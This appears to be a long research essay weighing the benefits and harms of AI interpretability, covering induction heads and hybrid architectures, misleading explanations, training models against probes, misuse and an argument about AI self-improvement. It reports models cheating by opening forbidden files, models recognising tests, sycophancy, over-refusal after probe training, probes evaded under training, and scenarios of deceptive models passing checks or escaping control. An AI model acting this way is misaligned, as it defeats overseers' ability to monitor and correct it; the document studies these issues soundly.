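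The experiment would have to be large. If auditors without internal access find 50% of faults and those with it find 65%, researchers would need about 170 faults per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. They would probably need fewer if all the groups examined the same models. No single company is likely to have that many well-documented natural faults, so several would have to contribute models and records of their failures. Even then, the experiment would cover only faults that somebody eventually noticed, and any model in the collection whose deception had gone undetected would be wrongly labelled honest.

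## Have interpretability findings made AI more capable?

Developers can use what they learn about a model's internals to build a better one. Hobbhahn and Chan described how this might happen, and others have named cases where they think it did. A case is good evidence of harm only if the finding came from interpretability, the new design depended on it, and the gain lasted in leading models. Most cases fail at least one of these conditions. The best-known case, which begins with induction heads, looks stronger in 2026 than it did in 2023.

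### How induction heads work

Suppose a language model reads the nonsense words "blim dor vash blim" and has to predict the next one. The words are new to it, but "dor" is a good prediction because it followed "blim" last time. Language models can make this prediction with two attention heads. The first head gives each word a record of the word before it, so "dor" is marked as following "blim". When the model reaches the second "blim", the other head, called the induction head, looks for a word with that mark, finds "dor" and makes it a more likely prediction.

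Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that, besides repeating text, these heads seem to play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text it is reading. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with an experiment on artificial sequences. When researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did far worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

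### From a finding to a design

Attention compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model avoids this by updating a fixed-size summary word by word. In 2022 these models were worse at language than Transformers, which rely on attention. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used induction heads to investigate why.

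They gave small models two tests. In the induction test, a model reads 30 symbols and has to recall the one that followed a special marker. In associative recall, an already established test, a model that reads "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, should answer "2". They also trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

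| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% | 25% | – | – |
| S4D, an existing state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces, another existing one | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing designs lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing words across a text. They built the H3 layer to provide both:

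*output = Q × D(S(K) × V)*

The layer computes three signals, *Q*, *K* and *V*, from each word. *S* keeps the last few words, *D* stores its input until the end of the text, and the multiplications act as gates. When the layer reads "2" in the example, *S* still holds the preceding "a", so the first gate lets "2" into *D*. When "a" appears again, the second gate lets "2" out. *S* does roughly what the first attention head does in the nonsense example.

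The design of the layer therefore depended on the finding, although the multiplications came from linear attention, an earlier way to reduce the computation attention needs. But the last column of the table weakens the case that the finding made models more capable. Gated State Spaces did worst on the induction test, yet with two attention layers added it beat the Transformer by 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 for H3 with the same addition. Most of the improvement over the Transformer therefore did not require a layer that could pass the test.

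In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) took the approach further by making the recall and induction tests harder, with longer sequences and more symbols. They used these tests to design a layer that worked without attention. Their model matched a Transformer of 335 million weights with 20% less computation in training, and the new layer ran 100 times faster than attention on texts of 64,000 tokens. According to *Interpretability externalities case study*, they wrote that the work "would not have been possible" without research that included mechanistic studies of Transformers. This credit is about as clear as anyone could expect, though people are often generous in acknowledgements.

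Critics have emphasized the Hyena work. *A rocket interpretability analogy* credits Poli and colleagues with breaking the bottleneck in attention, and uses their work to support the claim that AI companies will study models' internals to find inefficiencies. But they had tested Hyena on language only in models with fewer than a billion weights, and many ideas that work at that scale fail in larger models.

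### What survived in the models of 2026

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, commenting on the case study, wrote that people had credited interpretability with other gains before H3. As far as he knew, none of those gains had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted as models grew. He thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much. He said almost every attempt to build extra structure into a network fails because of the Bitter Lesson, with a few exceptions such as attention itself and better ways of tracking word order.

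He was right about H3 and Hyena as complete designs. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced a later state space model, kept the induction test but reported that H3 and Hyena soon stopped improving on it. But two ideas from H3 lasted.

One is the step that holds on to the last few words. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) describes a component called a short convolution, which mixes each word with the few before it, as a generalisation of this step. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) also uses short convolutions, as does Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) confirms that Kimi Delta Attention mixes each word with the three before it.

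In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that uses Kimi Delta Attention. Moonshot reported in Kimi (2026) that the model trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. GLM-5.3-Flash, from another developer, also uses this form of attention. The short convolutions seem to matter too. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) reports that removing them from two related designs with 300 million weights made the models worse at predicting text.

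The other idea is to keep a few attention layers and make the rest need less compute. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) says the H3 hybrid showed that a small amount of attention can make up for much of what state space models lack. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 both use three linear attention layers for each full attention layer, and *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) says such hybrids are increasingly common among leading open-weight models.

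The claim that no such gain has persisted at scale is therefore now doubtful, but it is hard to say how much interpretability contributed. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) traces Kimi Delta Attention through a series of improvements to linear attention and does not mention H3. It explains the short convolutions as a way to capture relations between nearby words. Convolutions were common in image networks long before anyone described induction heads, so someone might well have tried them anyway.

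The induction test also contributed less to the hybrids than their history suggests. Fu and colleagues wanted an efficient layer that could do the recall itself. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) shows that in current hybrids the full attention layers still look up the earlier word, while the linear layers help determine which word to look for. By keeping some attention, developers have partly avoided the problem that H3 was meant to solve.

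Other developers found a different way to handle long texts. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 and MiniMax M3 use sparse attention, in which the model processes each word using only a selection of the earlier ones. This fits an argument that another commenter made under the case study. If there are many ways to make AI more capable, finding one more may help very little, but a workable approach to a problem that nobody knows how to solve could help a great deal. If safety is the harder problem, an equally good insight could help more there.

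Companies don't publish the designs of their most capable closed models, so induction heads may have had more influence than outsiders can see. Chan himself warned that a run of failures is weak evidence about whether the next capability idea will fail.

### Sinks, outliers and blank tokens

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts credits the field with many more improvements. One is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network relied on and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier. Another is register tokens, which are extra blank inputs where an image model can store intermediate results. His most useful examples for language models are attention sinks and outlier values.

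An attention head has to divide a fixed total of attention among the words it can see. When none of them is relevant, it often puts most of its attention on the first word, which is then called an attention sink. Engineers who tried to save memory in long conversations by discarding the oldest words found that the model broke down once the first word was gone. Keeping the first few words prevents this. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have a related feature that lets a head learn to attend to nothing.

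Outliers are a few activations far larger than the rest. They increase rounding errors when engineers store activations with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. Suppose three activations are 0.2, 0.5 and 60, and the format has 127 equal steps between zero and the largest value. The 60 makes each step about 0.47, so 0.2 is rounded to zero. Engineers who know where the outliers are can store them separately and round the other activations more finely. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) continues this research in hybrid models with up to 397 billion weights.

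The remedies in these cases seem more likely to last than Hyena, and they depended on knowing what happened inside the model. Whether this work counts as interpretability depends on the definition. Potts includes informal analysis guided by intuition and experiment, which is reasonable if the field covers any explanation of a model's behaviour in terms of its internals. But nobody had to reverse engineer a network to notice that some of its activations were very large. Engineers had a strong commercial reason to look and would have run into both problems as soon as they tried to cut costs, so stricter publishing rules for safety researchers would probably have made little difference.

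### Early exits and Chinchilla

The logit lens, an interpretability tool from 2020, applies a model's last step to the activations of earlier layers to show what the model would have answered at each point. Early-exit methods do something very similar to save computation, stopping partway through if the answer is already clear. In a model with 80 layers, letting half the words exit after layer 40 would save about a quarter of the work. The same measurement can serve both interpretability and efficiency, but this doesn't show that the logit lens led to the savings, since researchers had built image networks with early exits by 2016.

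Critics also cite Chinchilla, the language model that DeepMind used in 2022 to show that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. This finding changed how companies trained their models and probably did more for capabilities than H3 and Hyena together. But the researchers reached it by training several hundred models of different sizes and fitting curves to their error rates, which did not require explaining any computation inside a network.

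*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) distinguishes reverse engineering a model's detailed computations from studying large-scale trends in its error rate. The paper connects the two and reports only one other known case of this, the study of induction heads. Chinchilla is research on large-scale trends. If it counted as interpretability, so would almost any careful experiment on AI, and critics would have shown only that machine learning research in general makes AI more capable.

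### Selling better models

H3 and Hyena came from academics who drew on other people's research. A company that sells interpretability, such as Goodfire, has a more direct reason to turn findings into better models. Goodfire hopes to let customers trace a fault to its cause, edit a model without retraining it, and control distillation so that only the desired behaviours carry over. In distillation, developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. At least this third aim would be a capability gain, because a smaller model with the same useful abilities is cheaper to run.

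Goodfire's essay on these plans contains no measured improvement. In its clearest scientific result, Goodfire's researchers recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, which suggests that Evo 2 had learned something real about evolution. This shows that people can learn from a model, but it did not make Evo 2 more capable. To show a capability gain, Goodfire would have to train two models with the same data and computing power, use interpretability on only one, and compare them on tasks that customers care about. The other model should get the best ordinary methods, because a weak comparison has previously made interpretability look more useful than it was.

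Anthropic also has commercial plans for interpretability. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the company would try to use it to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations. He told competitors who disliked this to invest more in interpretability. Such competition would bring money into the field, but companies would spend it first on findings that customers will pay for.

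### Opening up regulated markets

Interpretability could speed up AI development without directly making any model more capable. Amodei points out that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes uses because they cannot set limits on its mistakes. He calls opacity "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Better explanations might therefore let companies sell AI to more customers and spend some of the extra income on larger models.

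Even if all of this happened, the effect could be small. Suppose that AI companies' spending on computing power doubles every year, and that newly opened markets raise it permanently by 5%. Spending would then reach any given level only about 26 days earlier. With a 40% rise, it would get there nearly six months earlier, but regulated lending and similar uses would have to be an enormous market to raise spending that much.

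Explanations could also stop some uses of AI. A bank that discovers that its model infers applicants' ethnicity from their addresses would have to withdraw the model, which it might otherwise have kept using. Regulators might also accept a plausible but wrong explanation, in which case AI would spread faster without becoming easier to oversee.

### Findings that could slow development

Some effects of interpretability would lengthen timelines. Amodei argues that the opacity of models makes it hard to find definitive evidence of dangerous aims and to win support for dealing with them. He wrote that nobody has caught a model "red-handed" thinking about seizing power, so people are left with theoretical arguments that some find convincing and others laughable. If researchers did find such thoughts in a leading model, its developer might stop training it, and governments might make other developers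 do the same.

So far, milder findings have not had this effect. Anthropic published its findings about Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests when it released the model. Stronger evidence might be more persuasive, but it would also have to overcome stronger incentives. Amodei thinks that if the United States and China reach powerful AI at the same time, their rivalry will make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

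Interpretability might also slow progress by attracting people who would otherwise build more capable models. One commenter on the case study considered this a benefit, since it wasn't clear that such people would advance capabilities more in interpretability than in their old jobs. The size of the effect depends on where recruits come from, and would be close to zero for those who would otherwise have worked on evaluations.

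### How many months

None of the people who argued over H3 put a figure in months on interpretability's total effect. The writer of the case study thought only that H3 and Hyena would "probably not shorten AI timelines much". A rough calculation shows what an estimate would involve. Let *e* be the factor by which a finding makes training more efficient, and *g* the factor by which effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) grows each year. The finding then brings a given level of ability forward by

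*12 × ln(e) / ln(g)* months.

Hyena's 20% saving is equivalent to having 1.25 times as much computing power. Assuming effective computing power grows fourfold a year, that is a gain of about 1.9 months, but only if the saving holds for the largest models and every leading developer uses it. If the chance of both is 10%, the expected gain is about six days. If someone else would have found an equally good method a year later, the gain would last only that year.

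The same formula gives nearly eight months for Kimi K3, which Moonshot says is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor. But that 2.5-fold gain includes every change to the design, training and data, so the short convolutions may account for very little of it. It also measures Moonshot's progress against its own earlier model.

A serious estimate of the total would need four sorts of data:

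- results from training the same model with and without a component at several sizes, to show whether the gain shrinks as models grow
- the share of leading developers that use the component, including those that keep their designs secret
- records of where their engineers got the idea, and of what else they were trying at the time
- the dates at which people who had not read the interpretability research arrived at something similar.

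Companies hold most of this information and have little reason to publish it. Outsiders could still start with the short convolution, since its designers publish their work and it is easy to remove from a model. The existing test used models with 300 million weights. Repeating it with 3 billion and 30 billion weights would show whether the convolution, the component closest to induction heads, still helps in larger models.

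## Do interpretability tools create new risks?

Interpretability tools could do harm even if they didn't speed up AI progress. People may trust them too much, and developers who train a model against a tool may make the tool unreliable. Attackers could use these tools, and an AI system might one day use them to improve itself.

The evidence is strongest for the danger of training against a tool, because detectors have repeatedly failed this way in experiments. False assurance comes next, because researchers have often believed wrong explanations, though nobody seems to have traced the release of a dangerous model to one. Misuse ranks third because attackers have other methods, so it is hard to say how much interpretability adds. Self-improvement comes last because the concern still rests almost entirely on an argument from 2023.

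### Explanations that look right

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran two sanity checks on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that determined a network's answer. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that explained the network's reasoning should have changed completely. In the second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which leave nothing sensible to learn, and compared the maps with those from a normal network.

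Some methods passed, but some popular ones produced nearly the same maps every time. These maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any network. People had found them convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird".

Labels for directions in a language model can mislead in a similar way. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found a direction that made a model more sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user) when they steered with it. Researchers often label a direction by looking at the words that activate it most. For this direction, the pattern of activating words looked much like that of a random direction, and an AI labeller mostly described sentence boundaries and formatting. Anyone relying on these labels would have concluded that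 the direction had little to do with sycophancy.

A test that finds nothing can be just as misleading. Fel and colleagues tried to remove information about the background from an image model's activations, because the model was using it to guess a bird's species. One established erasure method leaves nothing for a linear probe to detect at the layer where it is applied. But a nonlinear probe still recovered the background there, scoring 0.84 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Within two layers, linear probes could detect it again.

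For example, suppose two activations always have the same sign when the background is water and opposite signs when it is land. Each activation is positive half the time in both cases, so any weighted sum of the two has the same average for water as for land. Their product, however, is positive for water and negative for land, so it separates the two perfectly. Later layers can approximate this product and so keep using the background.

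Wrong explanations do harm when they change what people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that behavioural tests catch 60 of every 100 dangerous models, that an interpretability tool catches 30, and that the two fail independently. Together they catch 72. If the developer skips the tests whenever the tool finds nothing wrong, only 30 are caught. If it skips them in more than about 29% of those cases, it catches fewer than 60 and would be better off without the tool.

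Segerie described how easily this confidence grows. After five hours studying induction heads, he felt that he understood much more, but he later put this down to a false sense of understanding. He also claimed more broadly that part of safety research exists to make capability research at large companies look legitimate. He quoted a post about the closing of the Lightcone Offices, a workspace for AI safety researchers. The post's writer thought that many alignment researchers were mainly trying to make alignment "seem legit". Segerie admitted that his criticism was not specific to interpretability. Both he and the post's writer were reporting impressions, which are weak evidence about anybody's motives.

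In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) wrote that he did not trust any existing lie detector for AI models. He considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports experimental and "non-load-bearing". This is partly reassuring, because results that no decision depended on cannot have caused a bad one. But Segerie could answer that a company gains legitimacy from publishing impressive analysis even if it does not affect any decisions.

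Behavioural tests can also give false assurance, as Anthropic's did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised them as tests. Interpretability researchers found the errors described here themselves, by checking one method against another. Their checks are a good reason to publish every explanation with the tests it has passed, but they don't protect a developer who sees only the explanation.

### Training against the detector

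Developers who can detect something bad inside a model may want to penalise the model for it during training. Suppose the developer of the invented two-activation network penalises every positive poison reading while the model is recommending a food. Training could make the model recommend safer food, but it could also turn the poison direction by 90 degrees, from (−0.5, −0.87) to (0.87, −0.5). The old probe would then read zero for poison, and later parts of the network could learn to use the new direction. A real model has thousands of activations, so training could move the direction in many more ways.

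Researchers already disagreed in 2022 about whether to use interpretability tools during training. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda doubted that a tool would keep working under the pressure of training, and preferred to save it for checking finished models. Others in his discussion group took the opposite view. They thought a sophisticated deceiver might pass such a check by acting on habit and hardly ever thinking about deception. Using the tool throughout training might prevent such a model from developing, because it would presumably have to be a clumsy deceiver first, and the tool could catch it then. Nanda's list also mentions a compromise, in which a model could fool the tool but only at some disadvantage to itself, so training would tend to favour honest models.

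In an early experiment, Wehner and Fritz (*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, 2025) trained models of about a billion weights against probes for toxic language. Newly trained probes could still detect toxicity afterwards, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had stopped reasoning in toxic ways or merely stopped writing toxic text.

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, started with models that would answer harmful requests and tried to make them safer using probes as the only training signal. When the probe stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero, but the models still helped with harmful requests. Nanda had feared this failure, in which the probe stops detecting a problem that remains in the model's behaviour.

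The models became much less harmful when the probe was updated after every training step. In a separate experiment on honesty, a model's score for not contradicting its own beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Probes trained from scratch afterwards detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as probes had before the training.

The safer models still behaved oddly. The penalty discouraged harmful answers without specifying what a good answer looks like, so the models almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others often produced garbled text. The honest models did not have this problem.

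Fel and colleagues looked more closely at why a detector fails. Let *s* be a probe's score for an answer and *p* the probability that the model gives that answer. If ∇ stands for how a quantity changes with the model's weights, then

*∇(average s) = average of (s × ∇ log p) + average of ∇s*

Training lowers the average score by moving the weights in the opposite direction. The first term makes the model less likely to give high-scoring answers. The second changes the model's activations so that the same answer gets a lower score. Developers can leave out the second term by blocking the training signal from passing through the probe.

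They tested both versions on a number puzzle whose target number was in a file the model was told not to open. With ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden file of solutions, although the training had not included them. The original model opened that file in 30% of attempts, and the models trained with the probe opened it in at most 0.4%.

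The cheating nearly disappeared with or without the second term, but the original probe kept working much better when that term was left out. Guessing would again score 0.5 in the table.

| Behaviour penalised | Second term included? | Effect on the behaviour | Original probe | New probe after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file | No | Nearly eliminated | 0.98, then 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
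| Opening the forbidden file | Yes | Nearly eliminated | 0.98, then 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Giving harmful answers | Yes | Harmfulness score fell from about 0.7 to 0.16–0.19 | 0.87, then 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

In a longer run on harmful answers, the original probe's score fell to 0.30, meaning it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Training had also made some activations so large that the researchers' rules excluded them from the penalty, so a low penalty no longer meant the model was behaving well.

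The best results on harmful answers came from scoring each answer with an untouched copy of the original model. Training cannot change the copy's activations, so the model being trained can lower its score only by writing something different. The harmfulness score fell to 0.01, and the original probe lost only 0.02 or 0.03. But the models refused 14–20% of safe requests, and in longer runs they wrote long moralising passages or refused repeatedly, which also scored low for harmfulness.

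Internal signals can also help correct faults that are hard to find in the training data. Fel and colleagues studied a model that became more sycophantic during one stage of training. Fewer than 1% of the examples in that stage looked sycophantic, so filtering them out barely helped. Penalising the model for relying on the sycophancy direction prevented the increase and kept the stage's other benefits. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used internal signals to reduce hallucinations, or invented facts, by 58%. That figure includes the effect of picking the best of 32 attempts and correcting answers while the model was writing them. Without these corrections, the reduction was 31%.

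### Whether to keep some tools out of training

Nanda doubted in 2022 that an interpretability tool would keep working once it was used in training, but in February 2026 he argued that researchers should study the question. Some safety researchers called training on internals "the most forbidden technique" and criticised Goodfire, which employs Fel and his colleagues, for investing in it. They argue mainly that developers need a detector they have never trained against, just as a teacher needs exam questions students have not practised.

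One critic argued that training on a model's internals might be a special case. If developers train on a model's behaviour, they can still check its chain of thought, and then its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, it may only have become harder to detect, and they have no deeper level left to check. Nanda replied that there are many tools for examining internals, so training might break a linear probe but leave other tools intact. He also saw no fundamental reason why developers should train on behaviour but never on internals.

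They also disagreed about what companies would do. Nanda expected them to avoid the technique for now because adding it to their training systems would be very troublesome, but another commenter thought this would take a few days. The critic expected companies to use any profitable method until somebody proved that it hides bad behaviour, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

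Nanda was more worried about retraining the probe regularly, which he guessed would eventually produce a model that no probe can read easily. Later experiments give mixed evidence. Libon and colleagues had to update the probe regularly to improve behaviour, and simple probes still worked afterwards. Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed an unwanted concept from a tiny artificial network. When they refitted the filter every ten steps or fewer, the network came to store the concept as a product, like the one in the water-and-land example. A linear probe then found almost nothing, although the network still used the concept. Fel and colleagues saw little sign of this in language models trained to avoid harmful answers.

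In most of these experiments, a newly trained probe could still find the concept, but training a probe requires labelled examples. Researchers could label harmful answers and forbidden actions because people can recognise a harmful answer or see that a model opened a forbidden file. The examples of dishonesty came from models that researchers had instructed to lie. If a model hides its aims well, nobody knows which examples to label as deceptive, and developers may be left with the old probe, which the model's training has made less reliable.

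Until someone solves this problem, developers have good reason to keep some deception detectors out of training. There is less reason for caution when people can recognise a fault from behaviour, because developers can then check whether it is really gone. Fel and colleagues got mostly favourable results on models with up to 32 billion weights, but they leave open whether these results will hold for the largest models.

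### Attackers and stolen records

Knowledge of a model's internals can help people remove the safeguards from openly released models. Libon and colleagues tried one common removal method on the models they trained with updated probes. It raised the harmfulness score of a standard Llama model from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of their own models by at most 0.07. Training on internals may therefore make some safeguards harder to remove. They did not try attacks designed to defeat their training, and they do not claim the models are secure.

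Interpretability tools pose less danger with closed models, because users normally cannot access the weights or activations. The danger would grow if someone stole the weights, but a thief could also retrain the model without understanding how it works. Interpretability adds most to the danger when it reduces the resources or skill an attack requires, and nobody has measured that effect well.

Leventov worried about a different kind of theft, in which an attacker steals a readable record of an AI system's reasoning. A system with good aims might have to think about dangerous things to reach a harmless conclusion. To plan a defence against a biological attack, for example, it might work out how someone could carry one out. Its final answer might mention only vaccines and monitoring, but a good interpretability tool could make the rest of its reasoning readable.

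In the discussion of *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, he suggested that developers might even have to scramble such reasoning cryptographically. But this would also stop overseers from reading it, and they might need to know whether the system was planning a defence or an attack. Developers could instead keep fewer records and restrict access to them, as they already restrict access to model weights. The worry becomes more serious as tools improve, because today's lists of words and features contain far less detail than a written plan.

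### An AI system that rewrites itself

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* had an unusual start. Its writer withdrew an earlier version after a reader warned that it might give people a dangerous idea. The writer posted it again about 12 days later, in May 2023, because OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 and there seemed little left to hide. The argument has six main premises:

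1. An AI system with access to its own weights becomes good enough at interpretability to work out the algorithms inside its network.
2. It can rewrite at least the important parts as ordinary code.
3. The code is easier to understand and improve than the weights, and runs efficiently on existing hardware.
4. Far greater intelligence is possible than training neural networks can achieve.
5. Each improvement to the code makes a larger one possible.
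6. The methods that made the original system safe do not keep up with its new abilities, and understanding its network does not reveal how to fix this.

If all six hold, the system could improve very quickly without the huge computers that trained it, and the cost of training would not slow AI down.

Whether progress is steady or explosive depends on the fifth premise. Suppose the first rewrite improves the system by 10 points, and each later rewrite brings *k* times the previous gain. If *k* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If *k* is 1.1, the total is more than 570 after 20 rewrites and keeps growing. The post assumes that *k* can be above 1 but gives no evidence for a particular value.

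To support the second premise, the writer later told a commenter about a small network that had learned modular addition (clock arithmetic). Researchers found that the network used a strangely roundabout method, though a conventional program could do the same sum in a few instructions. If the rest of a network is equally inefficient, an AI system would gain a great deal by rewriting itself.

A commenter with a couple of decades of experience with neural networks thought arithmetic was a special case. Planning a journey, for example, involves searching through possible steps. A programmer can write the search in a few lines, but it works well only with good guesses about which steps to try, and these come from a large body of learned associations that may have no short description. The commenter added that a network can go on learning, which fixed code would do less well. The writer replied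 that nobody can be sure better algorithms don't exist, but admitted that the efficiency of the code was perhaps the shakiest assumption.

Another reader doubted the first premise, arguing that a network would have to be larger than itself to represent everything it contains. The writer replied that the network could study itself piece by piece, since researchers have already explained some circuits separately. This is fair if the pieces can be understood one at a time, but Krueger and Nanda's exchange about reassembling the parts of a network suggests that the last steps would be hard.

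The first commenter also questioned how much interpretability would add to the danger. An unaligned system already more capable than humans might not need to improve itself to escape control, and a well-aligned one would probably try to keep its aims while it improved. The post mentions two other routes to rapid improvement, in which AI systems design better chips or better networks. Interpretability would therefore be a third route, and it would matter most if the other two proved slow.

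The post's main remedy was to forbid AI systems from examining their own weights. One commenter objected that a system might train a close copy of itself and study that, but another expected the copy to have different weights and perhaps different goals. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* shares the post's worry and calls insights that would help an AI interpret itself "especially daunting".

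AI agents already do some interpretability research, which matters for finishing the work in time, but their current work is very different from this scenario. Fel and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 a task involving a model meant to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. In the model's training images, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, so the model could learn to look for the tube instead. The researchers selected 120 features from a sparse autoencoder, and the agent labelled each one and scored how likely it was to be a misleading cue.

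The agent picked out drains and, in one version, also heart monitor leads and text at the edge of the image. The researchers used its scores to train the model to rely less on such cues. This raised accuracy on the hardest group of patients from 33% to 56% or more in several versions. A model trained on balanced data reached 56%.

This agent labelled part of somebody else's medical model, and people decided what it should examine and how to use the results. The model remained a neural network throughout. The post's writer had no objection to narrow tools that help people interpret models, and labelling features is close to that. The argument would deserve much more weight if an AI system turned a useful part of its own network into code that ran faster and worked just as well on unfamiliar tasks. A second rewrite that brought a larger improvement than the first would be the earliest real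 evidence about *k*.

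## Weighing benefits against harms

Researchers have tried several times to weigh up interpretability, but most attempts measured only the benefits. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* reports one attempt, a quick exercise in which Nanda had each member of a small discussion group score every entry on its list out of 10. The group's ranking covers the first 19 entries.

| Place | Entries, best first |
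|---|---|
| 1–5 | Helping other alignment research; auditing for deception; auditing a finished model; finding evidence about theorised dangers; checking each step when building a stronger system out of weaker ones |
| 6–10 | Intervening during training; predicting future systems; improving human feedback; training AI systems to interpret others; auditing a training run |
| 11–15 | Forecasting sudden changes; setting norms; putting tools into the training objective; a field that understands its models better; the claim that nobody needs a theory of impact |
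| 16–19 | Making people's ignorance of models more obvious; microscope AI; regulation; coordination between developers |

The group mostly preferred benefits that researchers could deliver themselves to benefits that need companies or governments to cooperate, and it ranked coordination last. Auditing a finished model was an exception, ranking third even though it also needs their cooperation. It divided the members more than any other high-ranking entry.

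Nanda told readers not to take the scores seriously or expect anyone to stand by them. One reader who repeated the exercise was much more interested in building trust between developers, the group's least favourite entry. A bigger problem is that the lowest score, zero, means that a benefit is worthless, so nobody could record that something might do harm. For example, one commenter thought that the entry ranked 14th, a field that understood its models better, would be a bad outcome because engineers would find and remove whatever was limiting their models' performance.

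### Best cases and side effects

In May 2022, Evan Murphy, who was writing a series of posts on interpretability, tried to judge the field by what it could achieve if it went very well. He described seven breakthroughs, ordered roughly from the most ambitious to the most attainable.

| What the tools could do | How this would help |
|---|---|
| Explain any network fully | Developers could find nearly any hidden fault |
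| Tell whether a model pursues a goal of its own, and read the goal | They could compare it with the goal they intended |
| Detect every lie a model tells in ordinary language | They could ask the model about its aims |
| Confirm that a model cares only about the near future | They could rule out most long-term deception |
| Locate what a model believes it has observed | They could search for beliefs that would make it turn on them |
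| Detect whether a model represents human beings | They could build scientific systems that know too little about people to manipulate them |
| Find what a model believes about the difference between training and real use | They could stop it from telling the two apart |

Murphy expected a lot from some of these. In one scenario, two copies of a model debate the first copy's ultimate goal while a perfect detector exposes every lie. If the model cares only about winning this debate, the first copy will admit it, and the second can only concede. If both copies refuse to answer, the model probably has a longer-term goal it does not want to reveal. Developers would learn something important either way.

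Locating a model's beliefs would help with a deceptive model that waits for proof that testing is over before misbehaving. That proof might be the factors of a number so large that nobody has factorised it. Developers cannot show the model those factors, but they could search its internals for the belief that it has seen them and check what that belief would lead it to do.

Murphy asked four questions about each breakthrough: whether developers would be training for the right objective, whether the model would adopt it, whether a careful developer could do the extra training without losing its lead, and whether the finished system would be good enough to compete. These questions covered some drawbacks, such as the computing power that the tools use. He dealt with faster AI progress in one sentence, adopting Olah's view that if interpretability greatly improves capabilities, it will probably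 improve safety much more. He gave no probabilities for the breakthroughs, although he hoped to estimate them later. He described most of them as if the tools worked perfectly, but conceded that a lie detector that is right 99% of the time might not be good enough.

*How interpretability can be impactful*, written two months later by a participant in a training programme for alignment researchers, comes closer to weighing both sides. For each benefit on Nanda's list, the writer considered what else would have to happen, what the tools would need to do, and what side effects might follow. For example, companies that can inspect each other's models may discover that the race is close, and those with a chance of winning may then take less care. A company might also design its explanations to persuade customers rather than to describe the model accurately. One of the worst possibilities is that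 interpretability gets capability research past an important barrier and the resulting models are too advanced for the tools to explain.

The writer did not estimate how likely any of these side effects were, or factor them into the conclusion that researchers should first build tools that can search a whole model and worry later about applying them to larger models.

### Whether anyone needs to look inside

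*Impact stories for model internals* describes an exercise from a workshop for AI researchers in the summer of 2023. The leader prepared eleven reasons for studying models' internals. Participants picked those that most excited them, then discussed what success would look like for each one and how it might fail. The leader suggested judging each reason by how much people would have to understand, how complete the explanation would have to be, and whether looking inside the model was essential.

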